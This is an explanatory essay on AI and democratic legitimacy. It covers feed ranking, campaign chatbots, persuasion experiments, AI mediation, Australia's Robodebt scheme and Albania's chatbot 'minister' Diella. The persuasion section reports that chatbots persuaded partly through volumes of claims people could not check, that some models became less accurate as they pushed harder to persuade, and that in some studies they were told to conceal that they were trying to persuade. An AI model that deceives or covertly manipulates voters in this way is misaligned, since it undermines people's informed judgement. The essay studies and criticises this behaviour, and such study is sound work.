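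A private owner is usually less dangerous than the ministry, because he can't pass laws and his users can go elsewhere. The difference narrows when he campaigns for a candidate on his own platform and that candidate wins. Secrecy makes both state and private control worse. The protesters with blank paper knew what the state was suppressing, whereas people whose posts are ranked lower without their knowledge may think nobody was interested. Jørgensen worries that we may be more complacent about censorship when the censor denies people a service instead of imprisoning them.

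Newspaper editors show that unelected influence alone doesn't make steering illegitimate. An editor decides what goes on the front page without needing anyone's permission, and she may openly want her readers to vote for one party. But she can't tailor the page to each reader, and because everyone gets the same one, a rival paper can point out what is wrong with it. X can show every user a different feed, and the researchers had to install software on people's computers to find out what the feeds contained. This contrast depends partly on there being several newspapers. If one man owned nearly all of a country's papers and used them to support his friends, many of the complaints about the owner of a dominant feed would also apply to him.

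Removing algorithmic ranking would not obviously improve feeds. In the Meta experiment, people who moved to chronological feeds saw more untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram. A more promising approach is to make feeds as open to criticism as a newspaper's front page. Legislators could require platforms to publish what their algorithms promote and to let independent researchers test the effects, without letting ministers choose posts. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a platform can currently change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing.

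## The chatbot: persuading voters and mediating between citizens

A feed ranks posts that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot can write an argument itself and answer the reader's objections. Campaigns use chatbots to win votes, and researchers have built one that helps people with differing views write a statement they can all accept.

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, calls himself "personally pretty against AI", but his campaign used chatbots to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Campaigns typically give the software their speeches and press releases to draw on, and it can then hold thousands of conversations a day. One Democratic firm, Vector Political, sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. Most American states don't require campaigns to tell voters they are texting with an AI.

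### Chatbots against champion debaters

The best evidence on how persuasive chatbots are comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). British adults rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI that argued for the policy, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

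The human persuaders had every encouragement. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI still moved opinions further than any group of humans:

| Persuader | Number of people | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
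| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | – | about 13 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more, and faster. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those who made more claims changed more minds. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Participants were also very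 bad at noticing falsehoods, since a persuader's share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

Facts probably don't fully explain why chatbots persuade people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people on the American minimum wage and on college fees for illegal immigrants. Instructing the chatbots to rely on information raised the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 to 20 percentage points but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 to 11. Conversations changed more minds when the chatbot suggested an action, such as ringing a state representative, but not when it gave more sources and numbers. However, people who were already being persuaded may have prompted more suggestions of this kind.

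In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 19 points on average, GPT-5 by 16, Google's Gemini 3 by 15 and xAI's Grok 4 by 12. The margins of error overlap, but the order was the same on both issues. All these models date from 2025, so the ranking may not hold for their successors. In the first experiment, Grok 4 and three slightly older models moved opinion on immigration by 20 points on average, against 13.5 for a campaign video. That comparison favours the chatbots, because the video lasted at most a minute and a conversation of seven exchanges takes much longer.

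### Getting people to act

Changing someone's mind doesn't necessarily get them to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to add their names and email addresses to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and facial recognition. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

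Of the eight methods in the second experiment, the ones that changed the most opinions were not the ones that got the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, though it still added 16 points. Letting the chatbot mix all the methods added 24 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign might therefore gain more by using chatbots to get its own supporters to act than to argue with opponents.

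The experiment with canvassers also measured donations. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

### From a paid survey to a campaign

The researchers paid their participants about £12 an hour, so a persuader could count on their attention in a way that a campaign can't. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reported that 5 to 10 per cent of people answer political texts, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more messages. A campaign that texts 100,000 people can therefore expect 500 to 2,000 conversations of that length.

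At Vector's rate, a million texts produce about 12,000 conversations. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) describes an American experiment in which about one participant in 25 went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them. If the same rate held for text messages, the campaign would gain fewer than 500 supporters. This rough estimate is probably too high, since many of the conversations would be short and people who answer a candidate's texts may already like the candidate. Such a gain could decide a close local race, but not many others.

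The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A campaign could get around this by texting voters in the last week before an election.

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT may matter more in the long run. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week, sometimes to ask about politics, and nobody has to pay to reach them. But in the experiments, researchers told the models to persuade, so the results don't show how far an assistant shifts opinions when someone merely asks it a question.

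### Persuasion or manipulation?

People mostly accept that others may try to persuade them and object to being manipulated, but philosophers disagree about where the line is. On one account, a manipulator bypasses the other person's reason. Cass Sunstein gives a mild version in *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), calling influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect. A chatbot that offers a voter 37 claims about a policy seems to pass this test, because she can reason about the claims. If some of them are false, the chatbot deceives her, but she may still be thinking hard about them. The chatbot does worse on the test if the number of claims itself convinces her, because she is then treating quantity as a sign of a good case. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell from their data how often that happens. A longer list may also persuade her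 just because it is more likely to include the one argument she cares about.

In "Online Manipulation" (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. By that definition the petition experiments were manipulative, because the researchers instructed the chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, although the researchers explained this to participants afterwards. A campaign chatbot that starts by naming its candidate discloses its purpose, even if it conceals that it is a machine. Labelling it as AI would fix that and might do little harm to the campaign, since earlier research found no sign that labels make AI-written messages less persuasive. Similarly, people mostly stick with a default even after they learn about it.

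Susser and his co-authors add that manipulators exploit weaknesses in how people decide. Loneliness and grief are examples, and so is being unable to check claims quickly. A voter checking 37 claims in 14 minutes would have about 23 seconds for each. Barristers also say more than a jury can verify, but an opponent can answer them and a judge can stop them. In a private chat, the voter has to do both herself.

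Michael Klenk offers a different test in "(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless" (2022). He notes that some manipulation is open, as when a relative guilt-trips someone in front of the whole family. He argues that people manipulate when they want an effect and don't care whether their method gives the other person good reasons. This test fits the chatbot best, provided we apply it to the people who deploy it. CBS News mentions research in which chatbots became less accurate the harder they tried to persuade. A sponsor who knows this and still asks for as much persuasion as possible without checking the claims is careless in Klenk's sense, even if most of the claims turn out to be true. If the sponsor instead checks the claims and removes the false ones, the persuasion is honest, however often it succeeds. Accuracy is achievable, since some of the models that Hackenburg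 and colleagues tested were more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

### One sponsor and a million conversations

Even if a campaign's chatbot makes only true claims and is identified as a chatbot, someone might still object that its sponsor can argue with everyone at once. A million 14-minute conversations would keep about 130 canvassers busy for a year, while software could finish them in days. The need for canvassers has also been a rough check on campaigns, because a candidate few people believe in can't find many volunteers.

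This objection is about equality. The equal-say argument for obeying election results works only if citizens have roughly equal influence as well as equal votes. If one sponsor can argue privately with every voter and nobody else can, each vote still counts equally, but the sponsor has far more influence than anyone else over how people vote.

Ronald Dworkin doubted that equal political influence is desirable. In "What Is Equality? Part 4: Political Equality" (1987), he separated the difference a person makes by voting from the difference she makes by also persuading others. People who argue well or are admired will always have more influence of the second kind, and equalizing it would mean discouraging them from taking part. But he objected to influence that comes from having an unfair share of the money. A chatbot's influence is partly of this kind, because its sponsor has paid for its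 ability to persuade.

Defenders of free speech would still oppose restricting the sponsor. T. M. Scanlon argued in "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972) that people who think they can judge for themselves couldn't let the state suppress an argument just because it might convince them of something false. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court called the idea of restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". A practical worry is that the politicians who would write the limits are the ones the chatbots might help defeat. Cheap persuasion may also help outsiders most, such as Parsi, who had little chance of winning in a heavily Republican state.

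These are good reasons not to ban anyone's opinions, but they are weaker against rules that limit every side's reach equally. Britain bans paid political advertising on television and radio for everyone, but leaves people free to make the same arguments elsewhere. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2013, by nine votes to eight. It is also uncertain how much cheap persuasion would help outsiders. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides rent the same model, power may pass to the company that built it, which can decide which positions the model will argue for.

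Governments also try to persuade millions of people. In 2016 the British government spent about £9 million sending 27 million homes a leaflet that recommended staying in the European Union. Opponents complained that taxpayers were funding one side, and a majority voted to leave anyway. Everyone got the same leaflet, so the other side could answer it, and British law bars ministers from publishing such material in the last 28 days before a referendum. A government campaign against smoking needs less restraint, because voters aren't about to judge the government's position.

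A chatbot that told each of 27 million households whatever that household was most likely to find convincing would be much harder to answer, whether it belonged to a ministry or a billionaire. Persuasion on that scale can be illegitimate even when it is honest and not manipulative, if nobody else has a comparable chance to reply. A sensible rule would cap each side's spending and require sponsors to publish the chatbot's instructions and source material, so that opponents and reporters can see what it is telling people.

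### Drafting a statement that everyone can accept

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind described a chatbot-like system that doesn't try to win anyone over to a side. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

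Five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several group statements, and another, trained on people's past rankings, predicts how each of the five would rank them. The software uses these predictions to run a simulated election and shows the group the drafts that did best. The five people rank those drafts and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce new drafts, which the group also ranks. Finally, each person chooses between the old winner and the new one.

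A small example shows how the simulated election favours compromise. Suppose five people rank three drafts. Two rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. Only one person puts B first, but B beats A 3–2 in a head-to-head vote because the two who like C best prefer B to A. B also beats C 3–2, because the two who like A best prefer B to C. The Habermas Machine's voting rule is more elaborate, because it has to handle cases where no draft beats all the others, but it would also choose B here.

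Over 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, although the mediators were amateurs with some training and a cash incentive. Opinions within the groups also converged. In one set of groups, the share whose members all ended up on the same side of an issue rose from 23 to 39 per cent. People who only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge. Groups that preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's converged about as much, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

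Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups that disagreed, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the machine's first statements and 36 per cent in those revised after criticism. Even so, people moved towards the majority's view more often than towards the minority's. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements caused the shifts. That is reassuring, but someone could presumably use such a system to shift opinion that much deliberately.

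The machine's goal isn't neutral either, because its designers trained it to maximise approval, and people may approve of a statement because it is vague. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the scholar Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. Sometimes a group is better off knowing exactly what it disagrees about. The machine can also record those disagreements, but only if its designers count that as a success.

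### Accepting a decision that went the other way

Political scientists call it "losers' consent" when people accept a result they voted against. The phrase is a little misleading, because putting up with a decision afterwards differs from giving someone the right to make it.

Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied whether AI could make people more willing to accept such results. They asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. An AI had already interviewed about half of them aloud for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half, including some of those interviewed, saw a chart on which an AI had arranged other participants by how strongly each was likely to support the proposal, and could click on a person to hear recordings from that person's interview. Everyone then learned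 that the vote had gone against them.

People who saw the chart trusted the result 0.71 standard deviations more, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 76th percentile. They also better understood how the decision was made. Their willingness to abide by it rose by about half as much, though that estimate is less certain. The interview made people feel more heard but not more trusting, and among interviewees the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had told their story were more invested in the outcome and more bothered by losing. With some 45 people in each group, the smaller effect among interviewees could also be partly due to chance.

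But there had been no real vote. The researchers fixed every result in advance and picked the people in the chart to match it, so each participant saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them about the $30 wage. This was a reasonable way to make sure everyone lost, but it means the chart increased people's trust in a decision they'd had no part in. One participant who saw no chart correctly suspected the process was rigged. Another, who saw the chart, wondered whether the percentages were real but felt reassured on hearing their own voice among the recordings.

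The experiment therefore measured only perceived legitimacy. An honest vote with an accurate chart might well have earned the same trust and the same survey scores. To judge whether a decision was actually legitimate, one would have to know whether the votes counted, who chose the proposals and the crowd, and whether the losers could challenge the result, and asking people how fair it felt can't establish any of this.

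*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* points the same way.

The 2026 paper describes groups of three dividing a charity budget, some with an AI facilitator. The facilitators didn't significantly improve agreement or make participation more equal, yet people preferred having one, mainly because it seemed more inclusive. They also trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitator was pushing the result in a particular direction.

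### Who sets the goal, and who can say no

A campaign sets its chatbot's aim before the voter types anything. She can argue back, stay unconvinced or stop replying, but she can't change that aim, and the campaign will go on using the chatbot on other voters. With the Habermas Machine, the designers choose the general goal of agreement and the organisers choose the question, but the group's final statement depends on what its members write. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the machine's statements as proposals, which participants can criticise and finally approve or reject.

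This difference comes from how the system is set up, not from the software. A council that wanted a new road could secretly instruct a mediating system to favour drafts that mention traffic jams. Residents would still write opinions and rank statements, but the council would be using the system to persuade them. To prevent this, residents need to be able to inspect the instructions, or have someone they trust do so, and to veto the statement before it goes out in their name. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run such systems, which matters a good deal if the operator has a stake in the outcome, as this council does.

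Participants also speak only for themselves. If 200 residents approve a statement, the other 50,000 haven't agreed to anything, and many may never have heard of the meeting. The council can take the statement as advice, but its right to build the road still has to come from the voters who elected it and can remove it.

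## The automated agency: Australia's Robodebt scheme

An elected government can still use its power in ways that nobody authorised. Under the scheme Australians call Robodebt, the Australian government used an automated system between July 2015 and November 2019 to claim that about 433,000 people had been overpaid welfare benefits. It had no proper legal basis for these claims. Recovering overpaid benefits is a reasonable aim for an elected government, so the case is mainly about how a government may use its power.

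### Dividing a year's pay by 26

Centrelink, which pays welfare benefits in Australia, calculates them by the fortnight. People with some paid work report what they earned, and their benefit falls as their earnings rise. Robodebt compared these reports with the tax office's records of yearly pay. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided a person's pay for the year by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. If this was more than they had reported, the system inferred that they had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. If they couldn't, the agency demanded that they repay the difference in benefit. The scheme went back as far as 2010–11, so some people needed payslips that were several years old.

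Robodebt used simple arithmetic that a clerk could have done on paper, with no machine learning. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar counts it among the "very simple" automated systems that governments use.

An invented example, with simplified benefit rates, shows what went wrong. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. While unemployed, she receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above $200. She truthfully reports no earnings and is entitled to the full 13 × $500 = $6,500 she receives.

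Her pay for the year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, which averages to $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. An income of $1,000 is $800 over the limit and reduces her benefit by half of that, $400, so she should apparently have received $100 a fortnight. The system calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by $400 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work, and that she owes $5,200. By the same reasoning, Centrelink would owe her $100 for each fortnight when she was working, but the scheme checked only for overpayments.

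Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Many people on benefits don't, because they do casual work or have a job for only part of the year. Peter Whiteford, an expert on social security, said in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that "we have known this for a long time".

The woman could clear her debt by finding and sending in her old payslips. If the café where she worked had closed, or she had moved house and never got the letter, she would owe $5,200. Robodebt relied on a default, like the British pension scheme, but a British worker who ignores her letter ends up with savings in her own name.

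### What ministers and officials knew

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) describes how the scheme came about, drawing on the findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. In late 2014, lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy pointed out that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. In February 2015, officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later didn't mention averaging. It stated that no legislation was needed and that income would be assessed the same way as before. Cabinet approved it as part of a package that was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

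By the end of 2016 critics were saying publicly that averaging was inaccurate and might be unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The government kept the scheme going despite numerous decisions by an appeals tribunal that averaging could not establish a debt. It stopped only in November 2019, shortly after its own Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

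Holmes found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the need for legislation had disappeared. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had acted corruptly. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer either for prosecution, because their key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal trial. It concluded that the other four people it investigated, including Morrison, had not acted corruptly.

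According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion and collected about $751 million of it from about 381,000 people. During the case, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging. The court declared such debts invalid where the government had no other evidence of steady earnings. The government promised to cancel them and refund the money, and it paid a further $112 million to settle the case.

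Justice Murphy, who approved that settlement, thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable. He saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of them new to the claimants' lawyers. Two claimants tried to reopen the case, and in June 2026 Justice Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. About 116,000 people registered. Those who had paid money they didn't owe can take a fixed $1,750 or apply for more by proving what they lost. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028.

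Money can't repair all of the harm. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reported the royal commission's finding that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

### Elected, but not authorised to do this

The law based benefits on fortnightly earnings, and ministers who wanted to use averaging could have asked Parliament to allow it. Morrison had promised in January 2015 to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and a minister might argue that voters had chosen a government that would be tough on overpayments. But voters also elect the parliament that makes the law. Christiano argues for democratic authority on the grounds that people who ignore a law put their own judgement above everyone else's, and this applies to ministers as much as to employers who ignore the pension law.

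If Parliament had approved the scheme, it would have been lawful but could still have been unjust. Legislators may base future benefits on a whole year's income, and people could then plan for that. It would be much harder to justify telling a woman who had followed the existing rules that she had been overpaid.

Cabinet's approval didn't supply the missing authority either. Cabinet can't change an Act of Parliament, and its members didn't know what they were approving. Lazar compares authorisation with consent, which is of doubtful value when the person giving it is uninformed. Officials built their system on a wrong answer to a question the law had already settled, so they weren't filling a gap in the law.

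### What people can demand of those in power

A government with the right to recover debts still has to do it properly. Lazar thinks the usual rules for fair procedure rest on five deeper demands, which he calls authorship, transparency, consistency, accountability and resistibility. These demands give people subject to power some power over those who hold it.

Authorship means that people know a rule before it applies to them and have a chance to influence it. Neither was true of averaging, because the government applied it to benefits that people had received years earlier, and Parliament never debated a change in the law.

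Transparency requires that people can find out how officials apply a rule to them. Centrelink's first letter referred to a difference between two sets of income figures and asked the person to confirm or update them. A recipient could easily read this and not realise that the agency would otherwise assume she had earned money in months when she had no job.

The system also failed on consistency, though less obviously, because it applied the same formula to everyone. Under the law, payments depended on what people earned in each fortnight, which the formula ignored. Someone who earned $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights and the woman in our example, who earned $2,000 in each of 13, were different cases under the law, but the system treated them alike. Software is very good at applying a rule uniformly, but that is of little use when the rule ignores relevant differences between cases.

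Australia had several ways of holding the government to account, including a tribunal, an Ombudsman, courts and a free press. They eventually worked, but took over four years. The tribunal could tell one person that she owed nothing while the agency kept sending the same demand to others. The Ombudsman relied on information from officials, one of whom gave misleading answers. Appealing was hardest for the people who most needed to. The Federal Court of Australia noted that many welfare recipients are poorly equipped to challenge a debt, and that the government had far more money and information than they did. The court thought the government should therefore have made sure of its legal position before asking anyone for money.

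### When enforcement becomes cheap

Lazar's last demand, resistibility, is that people should have a reasonable chance to resist power when other limits on it have failed. He calls publicity and resistibility "accidental virtues" of law, and traces them to the cost of enforcing it.

He compares this with insurance. Nobody used to be able to predict who would fall ill, so insurers charged people similar premiums, and the lucky subsidised the unlucky. If genetic tests let insurers tell them apart, insurers can charge the unlucky more, and the subsidy will survive only if someone deliberately arranges it. Similarly, a government that can't afford to watch and punish everyone needs most people to obey willingly, so it has to publish its laws and worry about mass refusal. Once software makes surveillance and punishment cheap, a government can manage without willing obedience and has less reason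 to explain itself.

Before Robodebt automated the process, staff followed up only about 20,000 cases a year, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Government to Pay $1.8 Billion Over Illegal Robodebt Extortion Scheme*. At that rate they would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people. Self-Employed Australia quotes Holmes's observation that the files staff had already reviewed had probably yielded most of the overpayments for those years. The work of checking had therefore protected people, though nobody designed it to, because staff who could investigate only a few cases had good reason to choose the ones that looked most like real overpayments. Once each extra case took almost no work, the agency could pursue the weak ones too.

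People also could not easily resist the scheme by refusing to pay, because the government could deduct the money from their future benefits, keep their tax refunds or take the money from their bank accounts. They could still complain publicly, but Holmes found that in 2017 the minister for human services used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. She called this an abuse of power.

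People could still resist Robodebt, unlike residents of a city where software makes disobedience impossible. They appealed, talked to reporters and eventually sued. Automation made resistance harder and slower, and the rest of the blame belongs to the officials who ignored it.

Cheap enforcement isn't bad in itself. High costs protect cheats as well as honest people, and a tax office that can afford to check only a few returns may never get to a rich evader with good accountants. Australian employers also deduct income tax automatically from most people's wages, which leaves workers little chance to refuse. Few people would want to give up cheap enforcement just to make resistance easier. A better response is to replace the protection that high costs gave honest people. For example, the law could require officials to find evidence for each debt before demanding payment, and to stop using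 a method once a tribunal has repeatedly rejected it. These safeguards would use up some of the savings from automation, so a government trying to cut spending may be reluctant to adopt them.

### Algocracy and the duty to explain

Some philosophers think that automated government has a deeper problem, which would remain even if the software made good decisions. In "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016), John Danaher argues that rule by algorithms, or "algocracy", threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. Roughly, he holds that these decisions are legitimate only if the people they affect can take part in making them and understand the reasons for them, which people can't do when the decisions depend on software they can't follow. Danaher adapted this argument from David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, who may know best without thereby having the right to rule. He doubts that we can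 avoid the threat by resisting such systems or adapting to them without giving up other things we value.

Software can be hard to understand because its owners keep it secret or because it has too many parts for one person to follow. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, distinguishes opacity that people could overcome by learning to read code from the opacity of some machine-learning systems, which even specialists may never fully understand. But a casual worker who receives a debt notice is unlikely to learn to read code, so even the first kind would probably remain a barrier in practice.

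Lazar thinks that people with governing power must be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether they are using that power properly and have a right to it. Citizens can judge this without knowing what every part of a model does, but they need to know which rules and evidence a system uses, whether it treats like cases alike, and who authorised each choice, in a chain that leads back to the voters. He thinks officials owe this explanation to the whole political community, not just to the person who gets the letter, because they act in the community's name.

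Robodebt is a good argument for that last point. If the government had explained the debt to our woman, she might have found her payslips and cleared it herself. The scheme might never have started if the government had candidly explained it to the public in 2015, including the lawyers' advice.

One objection to Lazar is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would prefer a drug that works for unknown reasons to a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that researchers can test a drug in trials, and that a doctor normally wants what the patient wants. Neither condition held for Robodebt. The government stood to gain from every debt it found, and it treated people's failure to disprove a debt as proof that they owed it.

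### Is opacity itself the problem?

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, finds Danaher's argument too simple. Volkov holds that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to other wrongs, by violating the public's rights or rulers' obligations to them. Volkov also argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be bound by these rights and obligations in the relevant sense. Philosophers' standards for human rulers therefore apply less strongly to algorithmic ones, and critics of algocracy need new arguments.

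Robodebt supports the first claim. The formula was very easy to understand and the scheme was still illegitimate, so a government can go badly wrong without an inscrutable machine. Publishing the formula on the first day would not have made the debts lawful or accurate. The harmful secrecy was in what officials told Cabinet and the Ombudsman. It was wrong largely because it kept an unlawful scheme running, and the scheme made people pay money they didn't owe.

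However, the formula's simplicity also helped to expose it. Anyone with a calculator and a year's payslips could show that averaging was wrong. If the agency had instead used a machine-learning model to estimate each person's fortnightly earnings, it might have made fewer mistakes, but it would still have been guessing at something the law required it to establish. The model's opacity would have made it much harder for someone with a false debt to show that the method was faulty, and harder for a tribunal to say why, so the same wrongs would have lasted longer.

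Lazar and Volkov would disagree more clearly about an opaque system that never made a mistake and charged only people who owed money. Volkov would presumably ask whose rights it had violated. Lazar could answer that citizens aren't being treated as equals if they can't tell whether the system treats them that way. This seems a little strong, since a system could be fair before anyone had checked it. But a person surely has a right to know why the state is taking her money, and if violating that right is one of Volkov's other wrongs, the two views are close in practice. Also, nobody could know that the system never made mistakes without some way of checking it.

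The case gives little support to Volkov's second claim. The ordinary standards for human rulers applied to Robodebt without difficulty. Judges asked whether the government had a legal basis for the debts, and investigators asked who had misled whom. The people who chose the formula could owe others an honest answer, even though the formula itself couldn't. The system also didn't exercise power itself by Lazar's test, because its designers could foresee and control what it would do. Volkov's claim may be stronger where a government gives an AI system an official position of its own and no minister or official admits to making the decision.

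## The AI minister: Albania's Diella

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as a member of his cabinet. He put it in charge of public procurement, the process by which the state buys goods, services and construction work. Unlike the formula used in Australia's Robodebt scheme, Diella has a title and a face, so it is a good case for asking whether an AI system could hold public power and who would answer for what it did.

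### From help desk to cabinet

Diella, whose name means "sun", launched on 19 January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for public services. AKSHI, the state's information technology agency, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions and put its digital seal on 36,000 documents, according to the government profile quoted in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

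Rama had just won a fourth term after promising to bring Albania into the European Union by 2030, and the European Commission regularly criticises corruption in Albanian procurement. He told a party meeting that "decisions on tenders will be taken outside the ministries" and passed to Diella, as reported in IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. (A tender is a competition between firms for a public contract.) The president's decrees were more modest. Those of 12 and 15 September appointed Rama and his ministers, and added that Rama would be responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" for artificial intelligence. On 18 September, when parliament met to approve the cabinet, an avatar in folk costume appeared on screens in the chamber. "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," it told members, according to VoxNews'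 *What happens to responsibility when power has no human face?*

In December prosecutors put AKSHI's director and her deputy under house arrest. They suspect agency managers of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) reports that the case also includes the alleged kidnapping of a technology businessman to make him withdraw from a competition. Nobody has found evidence that the suspects used Diella.

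The actor Anila Bisha, who lent Diella her face and voice, sued the government and asked a court to suspend the virtual minister. She says her contract covered only the assistant on e-Albania, according to Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). The government calls the lawsuit meaningless. If she is right about the contract, officials treated her consent to portray an online assistant as consent to portray a minister.

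### What Diella has decided

Diella seems to have decided no tenders. A year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that its role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the network that the project was still in development and that staff had only just finished writing the technical specifications, as reported in ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj has said she aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, apparently 2027, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

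*Më pak burokraci* (24 ore, 2026) reports that Diella presented a new model of centralised purchasing in a video message in November 2026. The nearest it has come to an official act is probably sealing documents, which is closer to clerical work than to awarding a motorway contract. The Albanian digital expert Ilir Kristaqi told the news agency EFE, in a report carried by ABC Color, that Diella was essentially a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

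### What the Constitutional Court ruled

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the decrees that mentioned the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility that neither the constitution nor any law provides for. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026.

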